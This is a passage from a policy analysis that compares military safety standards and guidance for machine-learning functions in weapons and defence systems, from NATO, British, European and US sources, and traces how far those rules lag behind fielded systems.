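| At least two people know each module's design, code, testing and operation thoroughly | Only on paper | Two engineers can know the network's structure and training, but not what its weights will do with a new picture |
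| Nobody can change the software without permission, and it cannot modify itself | Yes, if the weights are fixed | The program can lock the file of weights and check it before each flight |
| The system checks that inputs and outputs are reasonable before acting on them | Only on paper | Every pixel in a misleading picture can have a valid brightness, and "tank" is a valid output |
| The software has no unnecessary features, and every line of code maps to a requirement and a test | No | Nobody can map individual weights to requirements or show that the network learned nothing extra |
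| Tests include randomly selected inputs that reflect expected operations | Yes | Testers can draw pictures at random from the conditions in which the munition will fly |

The requirements that the classifier meets only formally are more dangerous than the one it fails, because a reviewer may mark them as met without looking further. NATO also advises that a module fit on one printed page. The short program that runs the network could comply if the network's weights were stored in a separate file. If there were 25 million weights, printing them at 500 to a page would take 50,000 pages.

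The second half of the rule on reasonable inputs would help, because it prohibits safety-related functions from acting on safety-related inputs that the system cannot verify. Under a strict reading, the munition could not attack based on a single camera image, and the designers would need a second kind of sensor to confirm the target. A supplier would probably read the rule loosely and cite the brightness check as verification.

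The rule on random test inputs is the closest of the five to normal machine learning practice. NATO reasons that designers unconsciously choose tests that share their own assumptions, and that random selection avoids this. The quality of the pool of pictures limits this protection.

Edition B has a sensible procedure for requirements that a program cannot meet. On a worksheet, the supplier answers yes, no or not applicable, gives the reason, and describes another way to control the risk. The buyer then accepts or rejects the answer, or rates the risk as high, medium or low. For the classifier, an honest supplier would answer "no" to the requirement on unnecessary features and propose a review of the training data and a second sensor as the alternative. An official reading that entry would see that the requirement was not met, which a coverage score of 100 percent would not show.

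### Treating the network as a black box

Edition B's chapter on software developed outside the acquisition program may be its most useful part for a trained function. Suppliers of commercial software usually release only the compiled product, so safety engineers cannot inspect the design and have to test it as a "black box". Engineers face a similar problem with a neural network, even when they have all of its files.

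For previously developed software without source code, NATO calls for special safety tests that cover the full range of inputs and inputs outside it. Engineers can also add a "wrapper," which is software that controls how the product interacts with the rest of the system. Testing must also ensure that commercial software cannot be the sole control of a hazard or cause one through a single failure, a rule that MIL-STD-882E does not have. If a program applied this rule to the classifier, a munition without an independent check would not comply.

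The comparison is imperfect because nobody can test a network on the full range of pictures, and a wrapper has the same weakness as the munition's position check. But a review board could already apply the rule against sole control without understanding the network.

NATO also counts a product's past performance only if reliable data show similar use for a similar period, and it requires engineers to assess whether the earlier operating conditions are relevant. A classifier with a thousand successful trials over desert would therefore get little credit for a mission over snow.

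One of Edition B's examples shows what can happen when this is ignored. Coalition troops marked an enemy convoy's position with a GPS device designed as a locator beacon for search and rescue. The device briefly lost power, and when it came back on, it transmitted its own position. A precision-guided weapon then struck the troops holding it. The device was good enough for search and rescue, but a brief power failure became lethal when troops used it to mark a target.

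Edition B also ranks evidence from strongest to weakest: analysis that shows the absence of dangerous faults, statistical analysis of realistic trials, demonstrations and reviews, and signs of good design and a good process. A classifier's developers cannot supply the first kind for the weights, but they can supply the second, so a safety case could rest on measured errors if it justified the statistical model and the choice of test conditions. Under this ranking, most of the Navy's fourteen tasks would produce the weakest kind, because they document how developers chose the data and the algorithm.

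AOP-52 is much less exact about the classifier that picks the target than about the conventional software around it. The interlock's software, for example, must represent "safe" and "armed" by patterns of at least four bits. Errors in up to three bits must not turn one pattern into the other, and the armed pattern must not be the exact inverse of the safe one. Two four-bit patterns that differ in all four places are inverses, so the shortest code that satisfies both rules has five bits.

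### Status, and NATO's separate principles for AI

Standards.ie, a reseller, lists NATO's agreement of 29 November 2016 as current. It is unclear whether the ammunition safety group has proposed a revision of AOP-52 or an annex on machine learning.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy set out six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These are commitments by governments, and they set no engineering tasks. A supplier could endorse all six and still not know, for example, how many pictures of ambulances to use in testing. The traceability principle resembles AOP-52's rule that every line of code must map to a requirement, but it includes no method for applying that rule to a model's weights.

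### The British aviation notice

Britain addressed trained software without waiting for NATO to do so. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates British military flying, issued a two-page notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems*, on February 8, 2024. It is addressed to everyone the MAA regulates and covers AI that directly influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features.

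The notice gives guidance but sets no new standard. The MAA wrote that the technology had developed faster than the standards needed to certify it. Until suitable standards exist, programs should keep applying the existing principles and frameworks, including the defence ministry's software safety standards and the civil standard DO-178C. The US Navy's ordnance safety office doubted that DO-178C could handle a trained function. Programs must show reliability and robustness, including fail-safe modes, in proportion to how severe a failure would be.

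If a program cannot comply because no suitable standard exists or the AI is too unpredictable, it can explain in its safety case how it satisfies the underlying principles, using evidence from rigorous trials, testing and evaluation. For the network that guides a refueling boom, engineers would argue that the remaining risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, citing measured errors and a monitor that stops the boom.

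The US Air Force's 2022 advisory is equally short and also tells programs to talk to the regulator early. Neither document sets a threshold for passing. The British notice is slightly more useful because it names the kind of evidence that can replace compliance, while the American one leaves the program to propose it. Like the American texts, the British notice overlooks networks with fixed weights when it calls AI "inherently non-deterministic". The MAA promised further guidance and aviation standards "in due course", but it is unclear whether they have appeared.

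### A directive for the whole ministry

JSP 936 has much more force. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) sets rules across the British armed forces and their ministry. Part 1 of UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive that all ministry staff must apply in every phase of a system's life, from early research to disposal. Suppliers share the work, but the staff are responsible for applying the directive.

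The directive covers much more than weapons. It applies to software that recognizes objects in surveillance images and to language models used in personnel work, but not to public search engines or low-risk office tools. The ministry counts data as part of software, as MIL-STD-882E does, which makes it harder for developers to disclaim responsibility for their training sets.

Several of its rules would change what an engineer does:

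- If an AI component carries a major risk or worse, the program should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get agreement at the appropriate level.
- If the ministry buys an autonomous vehicle designed for civilian use, the program must identify how military conditions differ and test whether performance drops.
- If AI advises an operator, the program should identify other sources of information, so that it understands how much the advice will sway the decision.

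The first rule resembles the Navy's second task, but a Navy program manager can leave that task out of the contract. The second rule would be valuable for the unmanned supply truck. If a pedestrian detector was trained on data from city streets, the data probably included few people in camouflage, and nobody in those streets was trying to fool the detector.

The UK Ministry of Defence allows departures from its requirements because some kinds of AI cannot meet them all. A program that departs from them must assess and manage the added risk. The directive has no scale of dependability. The ministry requires only that confidence in a system match the reliance people place on it, and the officials who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. British officials therefore face the same judgment as American ones when a classifier mislabels one ambulance in 20.

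The larger difference is in the standard behind the directive. The UK MoD says its primary software safety standard, Def Stan 00-055, already addresses machine learning, which MIL-STD-882E does not, though it says other kinds of AI may need additional work. Nine months earlier, however, the MAA had listed Def Stan 00-055 among its existing frameworks and found the standards specific to aircraft lacking, so covering machine learning in a general standard did not settle how to certify it.

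### Objectives from a professional club

The most detailed British work on trained functions is the third version of *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B). The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network with no authority to impose requirements, published it that January. A working group wrote it for developers, safety engineers and regulators in any industry, and it concentrates on systems built with machine learning.

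The club sorts its objectives into three levels. At the computation level, engineers try to prevent faults in the trained function and in the hardware and software that run it. At the architecture level, they make the system tolerate the faults that remain. At the platform level, they define what the whole machine should and should not do. In the munition, these levels correspond roughly to the classifier, the checks around it, and the rules for what it may attack.

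One of the club's architecture objectives is that the system tolerate operational inputs that are inconsistent with its training inputs. AOP-52's check for reasonable inputs can miss these. A picture of a snow-covered ambulance, for example, passes NATO's check because its pixels are valid. Under the club's objective, the engineers would have to show how the munition handles a picture unlike any in its training set. It might detect the mismatch and abort the attack. Reliable detection is difficult, but the objective identifies the right problem.

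The club expects users to provide evidence that they have met each objective, or a reasoned argument that a light treatment is enough for their system. It suggests techniques without requiring any of them. It deliberately uses words such as "appropriate", and users have to justify how they interpret them. This makes the objectives usable for both a car and a medical scanner, but a contractor and a review board could easily disagree about what "appropriate" means for a weapon.

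Developers use training data and test data, and an independent team may use "verification data" to check the result. The Safety Critical Systems Club allows the verification data to overlap with the other two sets, which is a weakness because any overlap would let the team check the network on pictures it had already seen. The Navy's rule on setting aside test samples prevents this.

Projects have used the objectives, and the Safety Critical Systems Club revised some of them as a result. For example, it dropped one platform objective because users found it unnecessary once another was made clearer. That is more practical testing than the Navy had reported for its fourteen tasks by 2022. Even so, the club says the objectives rest more on theory than practice and are not yet "proven through use".

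### The European list of risks

The European Defence Agency, which supports defense cooperation among European Union countries, took a different approach in a risk assessment guideline that its working group on trustworthy AI completed in May 2025. The guideline, an annex to TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), lists things that can go wrong as developers design, train and deploy a system. Each entry describes the damage, names relevant measures and suggests remedies.

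The TAID Working Group's entry on training data that do not match the real world lists causes such as different weather, different light and a sensor mounted in a different position. The group recommends collecting data that include these variations, filling gaps with simulated data, blurring or brightening test pictures to see whether the system still works, and detecting unfamiliar inputs after deployment. An engineer on the munition could quickly write a test plan from this entry, but not from JSP 936 or AOP-52.

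According to another entry, a system may assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. The confidence limits in the US guide for unmanned systems have this weakness.

The working group also assesses deliberate attacks together with safety, whereas Nagy had left them outside system safety. It covers attacks that fool a finished model, corrupt its training data, or extract information through repeated queries. It concedes that no single defense works against all of them and that defenses can reduce performance. This scope is more realistic for a weapon, because its operating conditions include an enemy.

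The list is less precise as a set of rules. Two entries have the same title, although one concerns test data that resemble the training data too closely and the other concerns bad labels. The entry on mismatched data gives bias, reliability and reproducibility as measures but sets no minimum for any of them. A program could use the list to find hazards, but it would still need a standard such as MIL-STD-882E, or a British safety case, to decide which hazards to accept.

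## How the efforts compare and how far they trail fielding

The documents behind the seven efforts all date from 2021 or later, except NATO's publication. No US program has to follow any of these documents unless its contract requires it.

| Effort | Author | Date | Form | Binding force | Demands on training data | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen machine-learning tasks | Nagy and colleagues, for the Navy's ordnance safety office | 2021–2022 | Study and task list | Only through a contract | Compare its emphasis with mission priorities; count gaps; set aside random test samples | Suggested 50 percent for emphasis; none for errors |
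| Unmanned systems precepts | Department of Defense | August 2021 | Guide | Only through a contract | Check it for bias; validate learned behavior before safety use | None |
| Revision F of MIL-STD-882 | Air Force Materiel Command, then a joint working group | Since January 2021 | Draft standard | None until issued | Not public; the current edition has none specific to training | None known |
| Joint level-of-rigor guidance and ENG 1410 | Probably a joint working group; Defense Acquisition University | By October 2024 | Guidance and course | None known | Course covers data quality and management; guidance not public | None public |
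| Data measures and adapted hazard analysis | Army Armaments Center; AMCOM safety office | 2021–2024 | Studies and an office's method | No known Army-wide rule | Certify it before training; measure six kinds of quality | None |
| Airworthiness Advisory AA-22-02 | Air Force | 2022 | Advisory | Advice from the certifying office | None | None |
| AOP-52, Edition B | NATO | November 2016 | Reference publication | Only through a contract | None | None |

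Britain's JSP 936 does bind the ministry's staff, but it has no pass threshold either.

### Common advice and rival scales

Most of the guidance advises against making a trained function the only safeguard against a mishap. The Navy team looked for an operator or a conventional device to check the function, the unmanned systems guide uses checkpoints, and the Air Force mentions "specific architectures". NATO bars commercial software from sole control of a hazard. Nearly all the American efforts started from MIL-STD-882E, whose matrix favors this kind of safeguard, so the agreement is less independent than it looks. Engineers can also follow the advice with skills they already have.

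None of the American documents turns the advice into a ban.

The efforts also partly agree on data. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concludes that a trained component's specification is its training data. Engineers therefore have to state in advance how much data they need and how it must vary. The Navy and Army work supports a similar approach. The Air Force advisory and AOP-52 do not mention training data.

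The offices disagreed on how to rank a trained function. Nagy and Sivapragasam kept the existing software criticality index. The Air Force drafters wanted a separate AI index, Schumeg wanted one for armaments, and ENG 1410 teaches one, but nobody has published a scale for any of the three. "Level 2" can mean the second-highest software criticality, one of Nagy's five grades of confidence, or, in Mutuel's usage, people and software working as a team. An engineer who changes jobs could confuse these meanings and order the wrong analysis.

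They also disagree about whether deliberate attacks belong in system safety. For a weapon, this difference probably matters more than the choice of index.

Engineers might not use a document even after it is published. Green's October 2023 list of standards relevant to AI safety work included the first edition of AOP-52, although NATO had brought Edition B into effect almost seven years earlier. The list also included an Air Force handbook from July 2000. A revised MIL-STD-882 might take years to reach everyone who needs it.

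### Machine learning in service

Project Maven is the best-known early case. The deputy secretary of defense set it up in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, and analysts in the Middle East were using its algorithms by that December. In February 2024, US Central Command used machine learning to help identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. People made the decisions, so Maven is a decision aid, though it is closely tied to the use of weapons.

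The other cases vary in how much they show:

- The Navy set up Task Force 59 in September 2021. Courtney reports that it deployed commercial sea drones with software that flags unusual activity, and that it deliberately went around normal acquisition practice.
- The X-62A is a modified F-16 that trained software began flying in December 2022. It flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, with safety pilots aboard who could take over.
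- The XQ-58A is a jet drone. Trained software flew it for three hours in July 2023 with nobody aboard.
- The Ground Based Operational Surveillance System, or G-BOSS, watches an area with cameras and infrared sensors. Green says its software uses machine learning to detect people and vehicles and track them from frame to frame, but gives no date for when the system acquired this ability.

The table compares these dates with May 2021, when the Navy team had its first fourteen tasks, and December 2026, when MIL-STD-882 still had no rules for trained software.

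| System | First dated use | Status | Role of the trained software | Navy tasks came | Years without rules in MIL-STD-882 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | December 2017 | Fielded | Decision aid | 3.4 years later | 9.0 |
| Task Force 59 drones | September 2021, when the task force formed | Experiment during operations | Decision aid | 0.3 years earlier | 5.3 |
| X-62A | December 2022 | Trial | Flight control, pilots aboard | 1.6 years earlier | 4.0 |
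| XQ-58A | July 2023 | Trial | Flight control, nobody aboard | 2.2 years earlier | 3.4 |
| G-BOSS | By October 2023 | In service; date of trained software unclear | Decision aid | Unknown | At least 3.2 |

How late the guidance is depends on which kind is counted. Voluntary advice was available before both aircraft flew, and the Air Force's advisory came out in the year of the X-62A's first flights under trained software. Only Maven clearly predates this guidance. The standard that contracts cite trails every system on the list, by three to nine years so far.

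The nine-year figure for Maven is fair only if Maven needed such rules. MIL-STD-882E covers software that informs people, though some safety engineers might say Maven did not need the rules because it controls nothing. A display that helps someone choose a target would probably fall into control category 3 or 4, and if a mistake could kill people nobody meant to attack, its criticality index would be 2 or 3. Both index levels require requirements analysis, which for Maven would mean examining the contents of the training images. It is not publicly known whether anyone did this.

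The services fielded decision aids first, but most of the seven efforts focus on vehicles and munitions. The clearest exception is Mutuel's analysis of a drone that recommends targets.

None of the five systems is known to have a trained function that releases a weapon by itself, so the timeline can't show how late the rules are for weapons like the munition with the trained seeker. Some makers of small attack drones advertise automatic target tracking, but they rarely say how much of the tracking uses machine learning or when a unit first received it.

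### Why the rules are late

Part of the reason is that there is no accepted way to show that a trained function is safe enough. The National Academies committee concluded that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. A learning algorithm usually keeps its average error low, which it can do by performing well in common situations and badly in rare ones. The committee gives the example of a program for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. It would have looked accurate on any test set where snow also appeared mainly behind bears.

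One remedy is a second detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can test it only on unfamiliar inputs they have thought of, and must assume that these resemble the ones it will receive. The committee says that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

George Pappas, an engineering professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, which is far from what a safety-critical system needs.

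This explains the lack of pass thresholds, but not why MIL-STD-882 has no text on the subject at all, since a rule about procedure needs no threshold. Courtney describes DoDM 5000.101, a manual the department's operational test office issued in 2024. It requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, and it requires programs to track changes in performance after deployment. The testers had no better theory of neural networks than the safety engineers did, but they wrote down the parts they could settle.

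The preference for outside standards caused the longest delay that can be documented. Based on the dates in Hales and DeLuca and Vega, the question of whether to replace MIL-STD-882 stayed open for at least 33 of the working group's first 36 months. The group began listing the standard's gaps in 2023, so the search for a replacement did not stop all other work.

The preference may still prove useful. An international committee is drafting ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for using AI in safety functions, and the National Academies committee expects it to become a foundation for standards on cars, machinery and industrial processes. If it is good, the department could cite it instead of writing its own. But it is not being written for missile seekers, and the National Academies committee suggests using guidance documents in the meantime because standards take longer to develop.

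The services have to agree on any binding joint rule, which explains why none exists and the current rules are voluntary. It doesn't explain why those rules are vague. The Air Force needed nobody else's consent for its airworthiness advisory, and neither did the Navy team for its tasks. Both finished quickly, but neither set a limit on errors. The rules are vague because the methods needed to make them specific are missing.

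Expertise was scarce. Green listed a lack of it among the main difficulties, and the National Academies committee found that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different norms and tend to go to different conferences. A working group can't judge a proposed data analysis if few of its members have trained a model. The shortage probably slowed all seven efforts, though there is no way to say by how much.

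There is less evidence about funding. Green called AI safety "young and underfunded outside of industry", and the department had an unfunded request for a basic system safety course. No published budget shows how much the revision of MIL-STD-882 was supposed to cost or whether it received the money.

Restricted distribution makes the delay hard to measure. Engineers may have been using the joint level-of-rigor guidance well before October 2024, and a draft of revision F may be circulating inside the government. The true gaps could therefore be shorter than the public dates suggest, but that would not help a contractor who cannot get the text.

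### The order to move faster

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. It orders the military to become "AI-first" and starts seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove and does not contain the word "safety".

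Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memorandum does not define "alignment," which could mean how well a model's behavior matches what people want or just agreement among offices. On either reading, he was telling officials to risk imperfect alignment rather than move too slowly.

Two of the orders could affect safety reviews directly. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not in statute. MIL-STD-882E is a department standard, and much of the review system rests on department policy, so the board could probably waive a good deal of what safety engineers now rely on. No such waiver is publicly known.

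The other order is to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of public release. Courtney reports that permission to run software on a service's networks routinely takes three to six months. If the model only summarizes documents, a shorter review may do little harm. If it recommends targets, replacing it changes a function that affects safety, and the guide to MIL-STD-882E calls for complete retesting after such a change at the three most critical levels. Thirty days would be a very short time for that retesting.

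Congress had taken a different line three weeks earlier, in the defense act for fiscal 2026. The text of section 1533 is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). It requires the department to:

- set up a team on AI assessment by June 1, 2026
- name organizations to lead on each area of AI use by January 1, 2027
- finish a standard assessment framework by June 1, 2027
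- assess all major AI systems by January 1, 2028

The framework must include performance standards and test procedures, and the Barrier Removal Board can't waive it because the law requires it. If the team meets its deadline, the framework will arrive nine and a half years after analysts began using Maven and about eleven months after the seven projects were due to show their first results. Courtney also identifies the second delay as a problem.

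The act's definition of a "major" system fits weapons poorly. The system must have at least 500 users a year, and it must be part of, or materially affect, an important information system. A program office could easily argue that a classifier inside a munition meets neither condition, while Maven-style software for analysts probably meets both. The law also doesn't name any safety center or weapon review board to the team, although the secretary can add them.

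Other provisions deal with oversight. Lawfare reports that section 1061 gives Congress more insight into the department's use of autonomous weapons, including its legal analysis. In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a program for reporting AI incidents. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (Brown, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind. According to a law firm's alert, *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, it would cover events in which AI causes unintended harm or could foreseeably do so. Safety engineers badly need such records to estimate how often trained functions fail in service. It is unclear whether the proposal is in the final fiscal 2027 bill, or whether the department set up the assessment team on time.

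### The dispute over safety thresholds

Nine months before the memorandum, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argued that the rush to adopt military AI was weakening established safety thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization.

The argument starts from nuclear power. A society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, which gives engineers a threshold. They then have to show that a particular plant at a particular site stays below it. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

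Khlaaf and Myers West say nobody has taken the first step for AI. Developers instead test what a model can do in general, which is poor evidence about a particular weapon on a particular mission. They criticize Task Force Lima, which the department created to evaluate generative AI, for taking this approach and leading to a unit for rapid experiments. They fear that officials will approve systems with only "a veneer of safety".

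Their paper also has a table of safety integrity levels, a scale for functions that are supposed to prevent accidents. At the lowest level, the function may fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed. At the highest, it may fail at most 0.01 percent of the time. If each wrong answer counts as a failure, a classifier that is right 97 percent of the time qualifies only for the lowest level. To reach the highest, it would have to make 300 times fewer mistakes:

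3 percent ÷ 0.01 percent = 300

Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 independent trials without an error. That would be a lot of test flights, but testing on that many pictures is possible.

Hegseth's memorandum strengthens their case. They had warned that officials would use a race with China to justify lower standards, and he told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. The people who might die from a wrong choice of target also have no say in whether to accept the risk.

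Khlaaf and Myers West are wrong that MIL-STD-882 defines thresholds for acceptable risk. The standard defines only levels of risk, and the right official can accept any of them. It sets no failure rate for software, so the department has no established number to lower for a trained function. It can still weaken the work done before an official accepts the risk, and that official's independence.

Much of their criticism is also about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Testers can evaluate a small classifier with fixed weights on its one task without resolving broader questions, though it may still fail.

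There is a stronger case for speed than the one the memorandum makes. Delay can also kill people. A unit without a drone detector may lose soldiers whom an imperfect detector would have saved, and tired analysts miss things in video. It is also unclear what a program would gain by waiting for rules that have been in preparation since 2021. The National Academies finding supports speed too, because if engineers can't check some assumptions before deployment, at some point only use will reveal the faults.

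Cummings (2026) offers some support for this in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*. Cummings, who directs an autonomy and robotics center at George Mason University, argues that real-world testing is essential for finding hidden faults and that relying only on simulation could be catastrophic. She prefers rigorous testing to a ban on AI weapons, but she wants governments to build physical test ranges and agree on standard tests, and she considers generative and agentic AI highly unsuitable for weapons. Her evidence supports getting systems into trials quickly, but not releasing them quickly.

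Learning from failure works when people notice the failure and can undo it. An analyst who sees a truck labeled as a tank can correct the label, and a safety pilot can take the controls. A munition that nobody can recall offers no chance to correct an error, and after the strike there may be little evidence of what input the classifier received. The case for speed is therefore fairly good for trials and for aids whose output people actually check, but weak for such munitions. The memorandum does not distinguish between these uses.

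### An argument in place of a threshold

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom worked in the Pentagon's AI office, tried to accommodate both speed and rigor. They proposed that every program defend one main claim: within its defined scope, the system will do what it is meant to do without unacceptable risk, for as long as it is in use.

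The work has three phases. The developers first describe the system and its mission, break the main claim into smaller ones, and decide what evidence each needs. For the munition, one smaller claim might be that it will not select ambulances in the regions and seasons where units may fire it. The developers then test the system, fix what they find, and test again until stakeholders accept the argument. After fielding, they watch for changes in its performance or surroundings. Retraining, an accident, or a new kind of mission can send the program back to an earlier phase.

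The proposal takes its definition of risk from MIL-STD-882E but also counts damage to the mission as harm. It would put safety, security and legal evidence into a single argument. Kapusta and colleagues give a good reason for combining them. A safety board might approve a robot's mechanical parts, and a security team might test its software for familiar weaknesses, while neither notices that a printed pattern in view of its camera can cause an unsafe maneuver. A single argument would close the gap that Nagy left when he put attacks outside system safety.

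They expect the method to save time mainly because developers would know from the start what they have to show, and because offices could share evidence instead of each ordering its own tests. That is plausible, but they report no trial of the method.

By design, the framework sets no required level of performance or risk, and it does not specify which methods to use or who should do the work. Developers set the criteria that others will use to express confidence. Khlaaf and Myers West would rightly object that a safety argument has to show that a system meets a threshold, and that someone other than the developer has to choose that threshold. Two programs could follow the framework faithfully and both call their remaining risk acceptable, even if one accepted one wrong label in a thousand pictures and the other accepted one in twenty.

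Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that the process needs more detail before programs can use it. The team that Congress ordered, led by the Pentagon's AI office, could supply some of that detail because its framework must include performance standards.
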